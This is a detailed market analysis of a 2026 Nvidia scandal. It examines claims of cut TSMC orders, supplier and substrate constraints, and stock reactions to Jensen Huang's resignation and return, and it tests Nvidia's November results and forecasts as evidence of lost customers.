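Nvidia had little room to cut its wafer and packaging orders quickly. Taiwan's exporters had already received many of their orders for the first half of 2027 by 9 November, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Chip Executives Expect AI Demand to Hold Amid Nvidia Inquiry* (2026), which relays reporting by Taiwan's Central News Agency. Nvidia could try to cancel or delay orders, but it might lose money or its place in the queue.

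Armina Rosenberg, a portfolio manager at Minotaur Capital, told Reuters that the chips Nvidia would ship over the next year or two were already in production. TSMC makes a chip in months, so this can't be literally true of chips due in late 2028. It is more plausible if she meant designs and production plans. Minotaur owns Nvidia shares, which gives Rosenberg a reason to sound calm. Together, these accounts suggest that a cut decided in November would mainly have affected the second half of 2027 and later.

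Nvidia was also paying to expand its supply just before the scandal broke. On 27 October, Wang (2026) reported in *AMD, Nvidia target substrate capacity amid 4x expansion constraints* that Nvidia would make advance payments to three makers of substrates, the bases that connect packaged chips to the rest of the machine: Ibiden in Japan, Samsung Electro-Mechanics in South Korea and Unimicron in Taiwan. The payments were meant to increase the makers' capacity 2.5-fold within three years. Nvidia was reportedly in talks with four more makers.

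These plans predate the first New York Times report by two days, so Nvidia could have changed them since. But they give Nvidia a reason to keep its packaging slots, because prepaid substrates are of little use without them. The slots are also scarce, and any that Nvidia gave up would go to competitors. Nvidia might prefer to hold extra stock for a few months, although old chips lose value once a new one arrives.

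The planned growth also means that a supplier could truthfully report a "cut" in Nvidia's orders while making more for Nvidia than ever before. Reaching 2.5 times the current level in three years takes growth of about 36% a year. If Nvidia had planned to raise its orders at that pace and then cut next year's figure by a tenth, its orders would still grow by about 22%.

The claim about reassigned capacity is the most credible part of the argument. People at custom-chip companies had an interest in saying that their customers wanted all the capacity TSMC could offer, but the July reports of a shortage support what they said.

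The usefulness of the freed capacity to AMD would depend on its type. AMD's next server processors, Venice and Verano, use TSMC's newer 2-nanometre processes, so AMD could not use spare 4- and 3-nanometre wafers to make more of them. Packaging capacity is somewhat more flexible, but CoWoS comes in several versions, and a slot set up for one design may need new equipment or testing before it can handle another.

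A rival that gained packaging capacity would still need high-end substrates. Wang reported that these would run short in 2026 and that the shortage would probably worsen in 2027 and 2028. Unimicron's new Nvidia-backed lines at its Guangfu plant should start up in the second quarter of 2027 and reach full use by mid-2028, about a year and a half after the scandal. That is too late to help a rival offered packaging capacity in early 2027.

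If Nvidia made fewer chips, it would need fewer substrates, and the shortage would ease a little. Substrate makers also want to avoid depending on one customer. They have been taking orders from AMD, Intel and Broadcom, which were willing to share the risk of expansion, and AMD has been investing in the same parts of the supply chain as Nvidia. But a supplier cannot simply send AMD the substrates it made for Nvidia, because each substrate's wiring matches a particular chip. Memory stacks also need testing with each accelerator.

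This favours rivals that already have chips in volume production at TSMC and spare parts on order. AMD might be one of them, but so might Google and Amazon.

### An illustrative example

Suppose Nvidia holds 60% of all advanced packaging capacity for AI chips, and one rival holds 10% and has every other part it needs. These shares are invented. If Nvidia gives up a tenth of its capacity, it frees 6% of the total.

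If the rival gets all of the freed capacity, its share rises from 10% to 16% and it can make 60% more chips. If it gets a third, its share rises to 12% and it can make 20% more. The gains are large because Nvidia is six times the rival's size in this example, so a small percentage cut in Nvidia's orders frees a lot of capacity relative to what the rival already has.

The size of the cut matters just as much. The right-hand column below shows the effect of Nvidia reducing its packaging by only about 0.5%, in line with the sales allegedly made to Alice Huang's network.

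| Part of the freed capacity that the rival gets | Rival's extra output if Nvidia gives up 10% | Rival's extra output if Nvidia gives up 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 60% | 3% |
| A third | 20% | 1% |
| A fifth | 12% | 0.6% |

The last row shows an equal split among the five companies that 3DNews listed. Even this may overstate AMD's share, since a cloud company that designs its own chips could offer TSMC a bigger order.

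Cutting orders by a tenth would make sense only if Nvidia expected its sales to fall by roughly as much. Based on its latest results, that would be about $11.6 billion a quarter, more than 18 times the alleged network's average purchases. A drop that large would require a broad loss of customers or much tighter export controls.

Shortages reduce the gain further. A rival that has substrates for only 5% more chips can make only 5% more, however much packaging capacity TSMC offers it.

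### Other reasons for Nvidia to order less

If suppliers did see Nvidia's orders slow in early November, the scandal was not necessarily the cause, because Nvidia was between two generations of products. In August, DIGITIMES's *供應鏈苦惱NVIDIA Vera Rubin青黃不接 ASIC、通用伺服器神救援* (2026) described a gap before Vera Rubin, Nvidia's new platform, reached volume production. In the meantime, Taiwanese manufacturers were relying on Nvidia's older GB series, servers with Google's and Amazon's custom chips, and ordinary servers.

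In a changeover like that, orders for the old product can fall before orders for the new one pick up. A supplier could see a cut even though Nvidia expected to sell more overall. Rivals might get some capacity for a while, but Nvidia would want it back for Vera Rubin.

A weaker outlook for the whole AI industry is another possible reason. 三立新聞網 reported on 17 November that the research firm SemiAnalysis had lowered its forecasts of worldwide spending on AI accelerators in 2028 and 2030 by almost 30% to 40%. SemiAnalysis blamed slower revenue growth at AI labs, more cautious investors and data-centre delays caused by the midterm elections. Nvidia faced the greatest risk of losing orders, and MediaTek's work on Google's TPU was also at risk.

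If SemiAnalysis is right, Nvidia will eventually place fewer orders at TSMC, but AMD will gain much less from the freed capacity because fewer buyers will be waiting for it. MediaTek, which the 3DNews report lists among the winners, would be among the losers under this forecast. Because the forecast covers 2028 and later, it gives Nvidia more reason to slow its expansion than to cancel wafers due in the next few months.

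If customers shifted from Nvidia to custom chips in 2027, that would not prove the scandal was the cause. As early as June, Joseph Chen (2026) reported in *ASICs are coming for Nvidia's GPU dominance* that a DIGITIMES analyst thought these chips could challenge Nvidia's dominance the following year.

### How TSMC, ASE and other suppliers reacted

*Nvidia's Taiwan partners rally despite Jensen probe* (Joseph Chen, 2026) reported that shares in Nvidia's main manufacturing partners rose on 9 November, which suggested that Taiwanese investors had not yet priced in serious disruption.

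The next day is more informative because it was New York's first trading session after STAR Market Daily's item. TSMC and ASE both rose more than AMD, although the item implied that they would lose and AMD would gain. Investors may not have known about the item, may not have believed it, or may have noticed that its claims were hard to reconcile.

If TSMC immediately reassigned Nvidia's capacity to AMD and Broadcom, its production lines would stay full. It would lose money only during the changeover, or if the new customers paid less. The same applies to ASE, which also works for Nvidia's competitors. On 15 November, 三立新聞網 listed ASE among the companies likely to gain from AMD's new server processors. Larger losses at TSMC and ASE would mean that their other customers were using less of the freed capacity, which would weaken the case that AMD would benefit.

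Most analysts who weighed the effect of Huang's resignation on TSMC expected it to be small. Those cited by 三立新聞網 on 13 November called it neutral. The outlet's *AI供應鏈肉粽頭 黃仁勳下台後15檔訂單變化* (2026) reported that TSMC's lead in advanced manufacturing and packaging would limit any damage, and that MediaTek, Alchip and GUC would benefit as cloud companies sped up work on their own chips. The policy analyst Ryan Fedasiuk also expected little effect on TSMC, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA CEO Exit Puts Asian Chip Supplier Capacity in Focus* (2026).

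TSMC's shares fell by 2% in Taipei on 12 November, but this is poor evidence of an order cut. The news about Huang's future had upset the whole market, which lost more than 1,000 points at one stage, and 三立新聞網 also blamed a dispute over personal data at TSMC. TSMC did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions that day.

Taiwan's economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, responded that the island's manufacturers had more orders for 2027 than for 2026. He argued that Nvidia could not make its most advanced AI servers without Taiwan. Kung was trying to calm a falling market, so he was not a neutral source, but his claim about orders is specific enough to check against the companies' later sales.

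Server assemblers had more reason to worry than TSMC, because a factory that mainly builds Nvidia machines doesn't automatically get the work when a customer switches to AMD or Google. Analysts disagreed about how serious this was. Of 三立新聞網's two reports on 13 November, one warned of pressure on assemblers that depended heavily on Nvidia, while the other described assemblers and makers of cooling equipment as stable.

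Investors in Taiwan started to favour suppliers tied to Nvidia's competitors. By 17 November the main gainers were companies connected with custom chips and AMD, according to 三立新聞網's *輝達風暴襲台廠2／輝達壟斷AI局面出現破口 超微、谷歌供應鏈機會來了*. Five days later the outlet described Taiwanese suppliers looking for new customers. Both reports are consistent with business moving away from Nvidia, but share prices reflect what investors expected, and a supplier might look for new customers just to depend less on one company.

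### The December rumour about shipments

In early December, a different rumour spread that Nvidia had told its server manufacturers to stop shipments. DIGITIMES's *鴻海、廣達未獲指示！ NVIDIA出貨傳按暫停、然供應鏈坦言「非全面凍結」* (2026) reports that people in the supply chain denied a complete freeze, which does not rule out a partial one. Foxconn and Quanta, two of the largest manufacturers, had received no instruction to pause or delay shipments. Asus and Compal also issued public clarifications.

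Even if the rumour was partly true, it would not confirm the November report. A shipping pause delays servers that manufacturers have already built or are building. It frees capacity at TSMC only if it lasts so long that Nvidia orders fewer chips.

DIGITIMES's *NVIDIA風波後 AI供應鏈看後市「三大變化」* (2026), a commentary dated 8 December, described suppliers as more cautious because of congressional investigations and tighter export controls. Suppliers thought shipments might slow for a while but demand for AI hardware had not changed. The commentary also linked Nvidia's difficulties to stronger momentum for custom chips.

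This prediction is milder than the one in November, and the cause is different. Customers who still want their chips will wait for them or buy from someone else. If most of them wait, Nvidia will need the same wafers and packaging slots, only somewhat later. AMD would gain capacity only if the delays lasted so long that buyers gave up and Nvidia cut its orders in response.

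## Huang's resignation and return as a test of what investors feared

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November and returned to the job on 23 November. Nvidia's chips and, as far as outsiders know, its customers changed little in those eleven days, so comparing the two dates gives a rough measure of how much investors thought Huang was worth.

Nvidia's shares closed 4.3% lower on the day Huang resigned and 31.5% higher on the day he returned. The gain was so much larger mainly because Nvidia had lost another quarter of its value in between, during a heavy sell-off in AI shares. After allowing for the market's rebound, his return still seems to have added at least $400 billion to Nvidia's market value. Most of that probably reflects investors' opinion of Huang himself, though this is hard to separate from the effect of the US government's part in bringing him back.

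### The fall on 11 and 12 November

Nvidia closed at about $173.73 on 11 November. That evening the shares fell about 8.6%, to roughly $159, after reports that the board was discussing Huang's future. The next morning the company announced that he had resigned as president, chief executive and director with immediate effect. According to Kiplinger's *Stocks Slip as Wall Street Weighs Nvidia's CEO Crisis*, his resignation followed reports of a second affair, with an employee he directly managed. Because the news that forced him out was not a new allegation about chips going to China, the day is a better test of how Huang's departure alone affected the share price.

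News outlets reported different figures for Nvidia's fall that morning because they checked the price at different times. *Nvidia Fell 14% After Jensen Huang Quit. Why Did AMD Rise?* (Ruchica S, 2026) lists 10.3% before the market opened, 13.09% at the open and about 14% shortly afterwards. The shares then partly recovered and closed at $166.19, down 4.34%.

The evening's 8.6% fall and the morning's 14% fall are both measured from the $173.73 close, so adding them overstates the loss. The sum would be a fall of 22.6%, to about $134, but the shares were at about $149 when they were down 14%. Someone who had bought at $159 the evening before would have been down about 6% at that point. After-hours prices are also less reliable, because few people trade then and a small number of orders can move the price a long way.

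By the close, Nvidia had recovered more than two-thirds of the early loss. Kiplinger points out that a 4.3% fall was not among its ten worst days of the past two years. The fall seems very small for the departure of a man whom the analyst Dan Ives had called irreplaceable a few days earlier.

One reason is that investors already thought Huang might leave. An announcement should move a share price only to the extent that it surprises investors. Earlier in the week, Jeffrey Sonnenfeld of Yale had put the odds of Huang staying at 50-50. If investors agreed, the price on 11 November already included half the cost of losing him, and the next day's fall reflected only the other half. Nvidia did 4 percentage points worse than the S&P 500 on 12 November, a difference of about $7 a share. The full cost of losing him would then be twice that, $14 a share, or about $335 billion for the whole company.

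The choice of Colette Kress as interim chief executive may also have helped. She had been Nvidia's finance chief for 13 years. Mark Malek of Siebert Financial called the appointment sensible and said she "knows every number in that order book". Her knowledge gave investors worried about customer orders some reason for reassurance, although she had never run the company.

### Why AMD rose while CoreWeave fell

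Nvidia's competitors gained on 12 November, but the neocloud CoreWeave fell with Nvidia.

| | Early on 12 November | Close on 12 November |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −10.3% to −14% | −4.3% |
| AMD | +2% | +5.9% |
| Broadcom | +1.4% | +5.5% |
| CoreWeave | −13.6% | −6.9% |

Jed Ellerbroek of Argent Capital Management told reporters that buyers would switch to AMD's or Google's chips if Nvidia's stopped being the best, because "the demand for the chips is not going down". Broadcom would benefit from a switch to custom chips. The investment bank William Blair upgraded AMD that morning, partly because of what the bank's analyst called a "leadership and regulatory imbroglio" at Nvidia. The upgrade probably contributed to AMD's rise.

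All four shares rose between the early figures and the close as the whole market calmed down, and AMD's lead over Nvidia narrowed from about 12 points before the market opened to about 10 at the close. AMD's larger gain at the close therefore does not mean that investors had become more confident during the day that it would take Nvidia's business.

CoreWeave may have fallen because it depends on Nvidia for money as well as chips. Nvidia holds a large stake in it and, under a separate agreement, has promised to buy certain computing capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell to its own customers. CoreWeave's need for chips does not easily explain the fall, because its data centres worked just as well after Huang resigned, and a weaker Nvidia might even have had to sell it chips more cheaply.

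That promise works like insurance. A neocloud borrows heavily to buy chips and repays the debt from rent, so its lenders mainly worry that the data centre will stand partly empty. If Nvidia will pay for some of the unsold capacity, that risk is smaller and the neocloud can borrow on better terms. A new chief executive might decide that such deals were too risky. CoreWeave would then pay more for its debt or buy fewer chips, and Nvidia would lose some sales.

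Some investors thought this would happen. Thomas Hayes, chairman of Great Hill Capital, called the resignation a "short-term death blow to the industry" because he believed Nvidia's vendor financing was over, Xinhua reported on 13 November. (Vendor financing means that a supplier lends to its customers, invests in them or guarantees their debts so that they can buy its products.)

CoreWeave's earlier rally explains part of its fall. The stock had jumped nearly 25% the day before, according to 金融界's *AI交易热情重燃！费城半导体指数大涨5.66%* (2026), and International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Tumbles as Jensen Huang Exit Rattles Nvidia-Backed Neoclouds* (2026) describes the drop as a partial reversal of gains that followed its quarterly results. Even after falling 6.9%, CoreWeave was about 16% above its close on 10 November, so some shareholders were probably taking profits. IREN, another neocloud,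 lost 6.5%, according to 财联社's *美股收盘：AMD“五连阳”累涨超40% 科技硬件链盘后利好频出* (2026). Nebius, also a neocloud, lost almost 17%, but it had just published its own results, so its fall is poor evidence of how investors reacted to Huang's exit.

Better evidence came on 17 November, when Kress discussed financing alongside Nvidia's results. She called neoclouds "increasingly important" but said Nvidia would take "a very strong look" at the customers it helped with financing, according to MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's stock pops* (2026). Although this seemed to warn of stricter terms, CoreWeave rose 9% in after-hours trading, IREN 10% and Nebius 11%, compared with almost 5% for Nvidia. Nvidia's good results would have lifted the neoclouds anyway, but their larger gains suggest that investors had feared something worse than stricter terms, such as an end to Nvidia's support.

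### The further fall between 12 and 20 November

A share that falls 14% and then rises 30% ends up about 12% above where it started (0.86 × 1.30 = 1.118), so readers of headlines about the two events might conclude that Nvidia was worth more after them than before. The apparent gain is even larger with closing prices, since a fall of 4.34% followed by a rise of 31.48% would leave the shares up 26%, at about $218.

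They actually closed at $165.05 on 23 November, 5% below their price before the resignation. The daily prices explain the difference.

| Date | Nvidia's close | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | $173.73 | |
| 12 November | $166.19 | −4.3% |
| 13 November | about $163 | about −2% |
| 17 November | about $155 | about −5% |
| 19 November | about $146 | about −6% |
| 20 November | $125.53 | −14.0% |
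| 23 November | $165.05 | +31.5% |

The price for 17 November comes from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall for 4th straight day as AI sell-off deepens* (2026), which reported that Nvidia had fallen 17% since the start of the previous week. The price for 19 November is calculated from the next day's close and percentage fall.

Nvidia fell another 24.5% in the six sessions after the day of the resignation. Recovering that loss required a 32.4% gain, so the 31.5% rise left the shares $1.14 below their close on 12 November.

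This explains the size of the rise but not its cause. If the fall after 12 November had nothing to do with Huang, his return raised the shares far more than his departure lowered them.

Other chip stocks shared much of the fall. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index lost 17.1% in the week to 20 November, and Nvidia lost about 23%. Investors doubted that heavy borrowing for AI data centres would pay off, and they expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates in December. 楚楚 (2026), in *英伟达暴泻14%，Anthropic跌8.5%，纳指抹去年内涨幅*, also cites worries about Nvidia's change of management, its financing of customers, and regulation. HSBC had already downgraded Nvidia's shares on 13 November and cut its price target from $360 to $170.

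Explanations differ most for 20 November, the worst day. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026) linked Nvidia's 14% fall to reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, was examining its accounting. 财联社's *美股收盘：AI交易遭遇猛烈抛售，纳指重挫5%* (2026) blamed growing worry about the company's future without Huang. According to 楚楚, the shares were already well down before the SEC reports appeared, and the reports did not specify what the regulator was examining or whether it would act.

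Neither explanation accounts for more than a small part of that day's fall. AMD lost 13.3% and Broadcom 12.2%, although neither had lost its chief executive and the SEC was not reported to be examining their accounts. All 30 stocks in the semiconductor index fell. Huang's absence may have made investors more nervous about AI in general, but Nvidia and its competitors fell by similar amounts, so the day's losses are weak evidence about Nvidia's own problems.

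### The board's reversal on 23 November

Huang posted online that he would be "honored" to return if the company asked, and an online petition for his reinstatement drew signatures from current and former staff and investors. Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, responded on the results call of 17 November that the board did not intend to bring Huang back.

Six days later the board voted unanimously to reinstate Huang. The company said that meetings with him had satisfied the board about his candour and ability to lead, and that input from senior levels of the US government had made it confident that his return posed no national security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*). Kress went back to being finance chief, and the board's inquiry continued.

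President Trump took credit for the decision. He had called for Huang's return on Sunday night, and on Monday he told CNBC that "the board decided to do what we wanted them to do", as Huamani and Madhani reported in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026). Jones said in a statement that the board believed Huang was the right person and that his return was in the interests of shareholders, staff, partners and customers. The statement did not mention pressure from Trump.

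Nvidia's shares opened at $165.57, according to Huamani and Madhani, and closed at $165.05, according to Xinhua's Chinese service. 财联社's *美股收盘：英伟达暴涨超31%，单日市值大增逾9500亿美元* (2026) puts the gain in market value at about $952 billion, more than double the previous one-day record for any company, which Microsoft set in July. The Straits Times' *US stocks rebound as Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO* (2026) reports that it was Nvidia's largest percentage gain since May 2003.

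The table below compares that day with the previous session's crash. Combining the two days cancels out much of the panic and rebound, making it easier to see which shares came out ahead.

| | 20 November | 23 November | Both days combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −14.0% | +31.5% | +13% |
| CoreWeave | −12.0% | +22.3% | +8% |
| Micron | −13.9% | +19.0% | +3% |
| Semiconductor index | −10.7% | +14% | +2% |
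| S&P 500 | −3.7% | +4.7% | +1% |
| AMD | −13.3% | +6.9% | −7% |
| Broadcom | −12.2% | +2.2% | −10% |

The closing moves of AMD and CoreWeave on 23 November come from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026). Broadcom's 2.2% is a late-afternoon figure from Dow Jones' *AI Stocks Surge After Huang Returns to Nvidia* (2026), so its close may have differed slightly.

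The order nearly reverses that of 12 November. Nvidia and CoreWeave, which had fallen that day, gained the most, while the two competitors that had risen finished well behind the index.

CoreWeave's share price recovered a lot, but from a very low point. During trading on 20 November it fell below $40, which was under its March 2025 IPO price. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Surges 31% as Jensen Huang Returns as CEO on November 23* (2026) puts it at $48.38 at the end of 23 November.

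### When AMD gave back its gain

AMD's shares lost their gain from the resignation the next day, long before Huang returned. They closed at about $553 on 11 November, rose 5.9% to about $585 on 12 November, and fell 8.75% to $534.06 on 13 November, which was 3.4% below their price before the resignation.

AMD's fall on 13 November was not caused by new optimism about Nvidia, which also fell that day, as did Broadcom and CoreWeave. AMD had risen 44% in five sessions, so it had large recent gains to lose once investors started selling AI shares. At $534, it was still about 31% above its close on 5 November, before the run began.

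AMD rose 6.9% on Monday 23 November, when Huang returned, but this was much less than its recent behaviour would suggest. The previous Friday, it had fallen about 1.2 times as much as the semiconductor index. At the same ratio, it would have gained about 17% on the Monday. Broadcom's shortfall, measured the same way, was slightly larger.

The simplest explanation is that the rally in AI shares pushed AMD up, while the return of its biggest competitor's chief executive took away some of the business investors had hoped it would win. Marvell's rise of more than 18% doesn't fit, because Marvell also designs custom chips for cloud companies and should have suffered in the same way as Broadcom.

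### Whether investors were buying Huang, the government's assurance or the market

The market's rise can explain part of Nvidia's gain on 23 November, but Nvidia's news caused much of that rise. Xinhua's Chinese service mentions a second cause, strong demand for shares after excessive selling the previous week. Shares often rebound after falling that far, and other good news might have set off a smaller rally.

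A cautious estimate attributes as much of Nvidia's gain as possible to the wider market. On 20 November Nvidia fell 1.3 times as much as the semiconductor index. Applying that ratio to the index's 14% gain gives an expected rise of about 18% for Nvidia, which leaves 13 percentage points unexplained, or about $17 a share and $400 billion in market value. Comparing Nvidia with the S&P 500 instead leaves almost 27 points unexplained, or about $810 billion.

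The next day's trading supports the view that much of the gain was specific to Nvidia. The semiconductor index fell 7.88% on 24 November and Nvidia nearly 6%, according to 中金在线's *全球市场：纳指跌1.48% 费城半导体指数重挫7.88%* (2026). The index lost most of its rally and was up only about 5% over the two days, while Nvidia was still up almost 24%.

The effect of the government's assurance is harder to measure because the company announced it together with Huang's return. Investors could have taken it to mean that the government would treat Nvidia leniently. Trump also said that Attorney General Todd Blanche had confirmed that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, which would matter to anyone worried about penalties.

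This was probably not the main reason. Even the maximum fine of about $15 billion would be less than 2% of what Nvidia gained that day. Only losing its right to export would cost Nvidia enough. If that loss halved Nvidia's value, a figure chosen only for illustration, investors would have had to lower their estimate of the risk by 20 percentage points over a single weekend to account for even the cautious figure of $400 billion.

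They had little reason to do that. The assurance was about whether Huang was a security risk, and the Justice Department's criminal investigation of Megaspeed and the inquiries in Congress were still open. The SEC had also opened a civil investigation into whether Nvidia's disclosures had misled investors, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Nolan (2026) in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*. Lawmakers from both parties reacted to his return by calling for tighter limits on China's access to Nvidia's chips, and Washington put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist the same day.

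Trump's intervention might have reassured investors about AI shares in general. Guests on an investing programme summarised by 24/7 Wall St. debated whether it had created a "presidential put", a belief that the president will step in whenever AI shares fall too far. That belief should have helped AMD and Broadcom about as much as Nvidia, but it did not help them as much. It may still have contributed to the wider market's rise.

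The remaining explanation, that investors valued Huang, best fits which stocks rose and which lagged on both dates. Joe Tigay, a portfolio manager at Equity Armor Investments, said Nvidia's earnings and near-term business would be the same with or without him, but the shares were a completely different investment with him in charge. On this view, Huang's long-term value comes from the deals he makes, the capacity he is willing to book and the customers he is willing to finance. Dow Jones reported that some analysts had worried a successor would slow Nvidia's dealmaking. CoreWeave, which depends on those deals, moved with Nvidia both times.

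But if Huang was worth so much, his departure should have cost more than the $14 a share estimated from 12 November. If investors on 20 November saw a one-in-five chance of his return, despite the board's refusal, the unexplained gain of $17 to $34 a share reflected only four-fifths of its value. The full value would be $21 to $42 a share, between one and a half and three times the first estimate.

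Part of that gap may come from the guesses about probability. If investors had been almost certain on 11 November that Huang would go, the fall on 12 November would badly understate his value. They may also have changed their minds after a week without him. David Russell of the brokerage TradeStation said that Wall Street had imagined a market without Huang's leadership and had not liked what it saw. The board's dispute with its former chief executive had also created uncertainty, which his return ended, so some of the $21 to $42 probably reflects relief that the dispute was over. Any settled choice of leader might have brought part of that relief.

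The rise also makes two other fears, lost customer trust and tighter export rules, look less important to the share price in mid-November. Huang's return gave customers who distrusted Nvidia over the alleged shipments to China no reason to trust it more, and the reaction in Congress made tighter rules more likely. If those had been investors' main concerns, his return should have done little for the shares or even hurt them.

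## Nvidia's November results as a test of whether customers cut orders

Nvidia published its quarterly results on 17 November, five days after Jensen Huang resigned. They were very strong, but they can't show whether the company lost any customers because of the scandal, because the quarter ended on 25 October, four days before the New York Times first reported on Alice Huang.

Nvidia's forecasts that day are better evidence. The company expected more revenue in the next quarter than analysts did, and it raised its growth forecast for the following year. Neither forecast fits a large, immediate loss of orders. A smaller loss could have gone unnoticed because Nvidia had other buyers waiting. Customers also order so far ahead that much of any effect would come in late 2027 or later.

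### The quarter to 25 October

Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier and 20% from the previous quarter, according to its results release. Net income was $65.3 billion. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion, or about 93% of revenue (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, 2026). Analysts had expected total revenue of $109.1 billion (Wheatley, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*, 2026), so revenue beat their forecasts by about 6%.

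Nvidia records revenue roughly when it delivers its products, which can be months after a customer orders them. A cancellation on 9 November would not have affected these figures.

The results do weaken one explanation for the reported slowdown in Nvidia's supplier orders, that it was caused by the gap before Vera Rubin reached volume production. By the October quarter, Vera Rubin was bringing in $20 billion, about 17% of Nvidia's revenue, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). The gap was evidently closing before the rumours about TSMC began.

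*Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of the company's regulatory filing, divides data-centre revenue into $60.1 billion from hyperscale customers, the largest cloud and internet companies, and $47.5 billion from AI clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises. The second group, which presumably includes neoclouds, nearly tripled its purchases in a year. Hyperscale purchases grew by about 71%, a figure calculated from the growth rates of total data-centre revenue and the second group's purchases.

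If hyperscale companies alone bought 10% less, Nvidia would lose $6 billion in revenue a quarter, nearly ten times the average quarterly purchases attributed to Alice Huang's network.

### The forecast for the next quarter

Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, for the quarter through the end of January. Analysts had expected about $125 billion, according to *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets* (Oreskovic, 2026). Even the bottom of Nvidia's range, $126.1 billion, was higher than that. Nvidia published the forecast after the board had opened its inquiry and Huang had resigned, so any large cancellations the company knew about should have lowered the forecast.

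The forecast is less impressive than it looks because the quarter has an extra week, as noted in the outlook reprinted in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*.

| | Quarter to October | Quarter to January (forecast) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $115.8 billion | $130.0 billion | +12% |
| Weeks | 13 | 14 | |
| Revenue per week | $8.9 billion | $9.3 billion | +4% |

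Weekly revenue would grow by only 4%, after total revenue grew by 20% the previous quarter. Wheatley puts the forecast year-over-year growth at about 90%, but without the extra week it would be closer to 76%.

Analysts should have known about the longer quarter, since Nvidia sets its calendar well in advance. If some overlooked it, Nvidia's forecast beat theirs by less than it seemed to, because $130 billion over 14 weeks is equivalent to $120.7 billion over 13.

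Slower growth could mean that customers were hesitating, but there are more ordinary explanations. Nvidia can't sell more chips than its suppliers make, and it may have forecast cautiously. If it beats its own forecast by 6%, the margin by which it beat analysts' forecasts in the October quarter, weekly revenue will rise by about 11%.

A small loss of orders could easily go unnoticed in the forecast. The 3% margin is $3.9 billion either way, about six times what the alleged network bought in an average quarter. Other buyers were also waiting for chips, so cancellations would lower the forecast only if they exceeded this unmet demand, and on 17 November Nvidia evidently did not think they had.

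Nvidia's forecast included no revenue from data-centre chips sold to China, so losing Chinese sales could not lower it. The forecast may still include sales to neoclouds elsewhere in Asia that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

The weakest number was the gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products. Nvidia expected it to fall from about 75% to between 71% and 72%. This could be a sign of trouble with customers even if revenue holds up, because a supplier may cut its prices to keep them.

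But price cuts alone would have to average about 12% to bring the margin down to 71.5%. Nvidia had little reason to cut prices that much within weeks of the scandal, when it had recently been short of chips. A rise of about 14% in unit costs would have the same effect, and Shilov reports that rising costs led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for fiscal 2028. 财联社 called the margin pressure temporary but listed it among the company's uncertainties, along with the management turmoil and new US export rules.

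### The forecast for fiscal 2028

In August, Nvidia had forecast that its revenue would grow by 70% in fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028. According to *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026), this was the company's first forecast for a year ahead, and it implied about $100 billion more revenue than analysts expected.

Investors wondered whether Nvidia would withdraw that forecast after Huang's resignation. Instead Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, raised it to about 75%.

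The increase is bigger in dollars than five percentage points suggests, because the percentage now applies to a higher starting figure. If Nvidia expected about the same revenue for the rest of fiscal 2027 in August as analysts did in November, the new forecast implies at least $37 billion more revenue in fiscal 2028 than the old one. That is about 15 times the alleged network's average annual purchases. Oreskovic also puts the increase at tens of billions of dollars.

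Nvidia's guidance can't settle whether Jensen Huang's exit disrupted the business. Kerravala (2026) argues in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that it can, even though the results can't. But the guidance came from managers who badly needed to calm investors, and customers had had less than three weeks to react to the first report. Nvidia had also made only one earlier forecast of this kind, so nobody knows how accurate such forecasts are.

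Still, Kress could have left the forecast at 70%, and investors would probably have been relieved. Raising it while knowing of large cancellations would have been a serious legal risk for a company already under investigation. The higher forecast is good evidence that Nvidia's management knew of no large cancellations, a narrower conclusion than Kerravala's.

### How the shares reacted

Nvidia's shares were up more than 2% shortly after the results came out, according to Oreskovic, and nearly 5% later that evening. They kept rising even though the board said on the call that Huang would not return.

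At about $155 a share, a 5% gain is worth around $190 billion, or about two-fifths of the lowest estimate of what the scandal had cost Nvidia by 11 November. If investors had mainly feared that customers were leaving, the forecasts should arguably have restored more of the loss. But investors may not have believed the forecasts, and the board's refusal may have limited the gain.

Wheatley wrote that the results had ended the slide in Nvidia's shares. Within two sessions, the stock closed about 6% below its pre-results price.

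AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026), an automated news summary, reports a larger fall of about 13% after earnings. But the shares did not close that far down until 20 November, three sessions later, during the wider crash in chip shares, so the figure reflects that day's sell-off more than investors' reaction to the results.

### Supply commitments, inventory and backlog

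Nvidia's commitments to pay suppliers for future products and capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer.

The 40% increase seems to contradict the claim that Nvidia would cut its orders at TSMC, but it may not include changes made after the quarter ended. Companies normally give such figures as of the last day of the quarter. If Nvidia did, the $390 billion reflects its plans on 25 October.

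The products Nvidia sold in the October quarter cost it about $29 billion, so its supply commitments equal more than 13 quarters of such costs. Kress said the supply agreements run to the end of the decade, so Nvidia doesn't have to pay for everything soon. But if customers left and nobody replaced them, it could end up paying for chips it couldn't sell.

Shilov puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion, about $150 billion more than its supply commitments alone. Promises to customers, such as Nvidia's agreement to buy some of CoreWeave's unsold capacity, make demand harder to measure because some customer orders depend on them.

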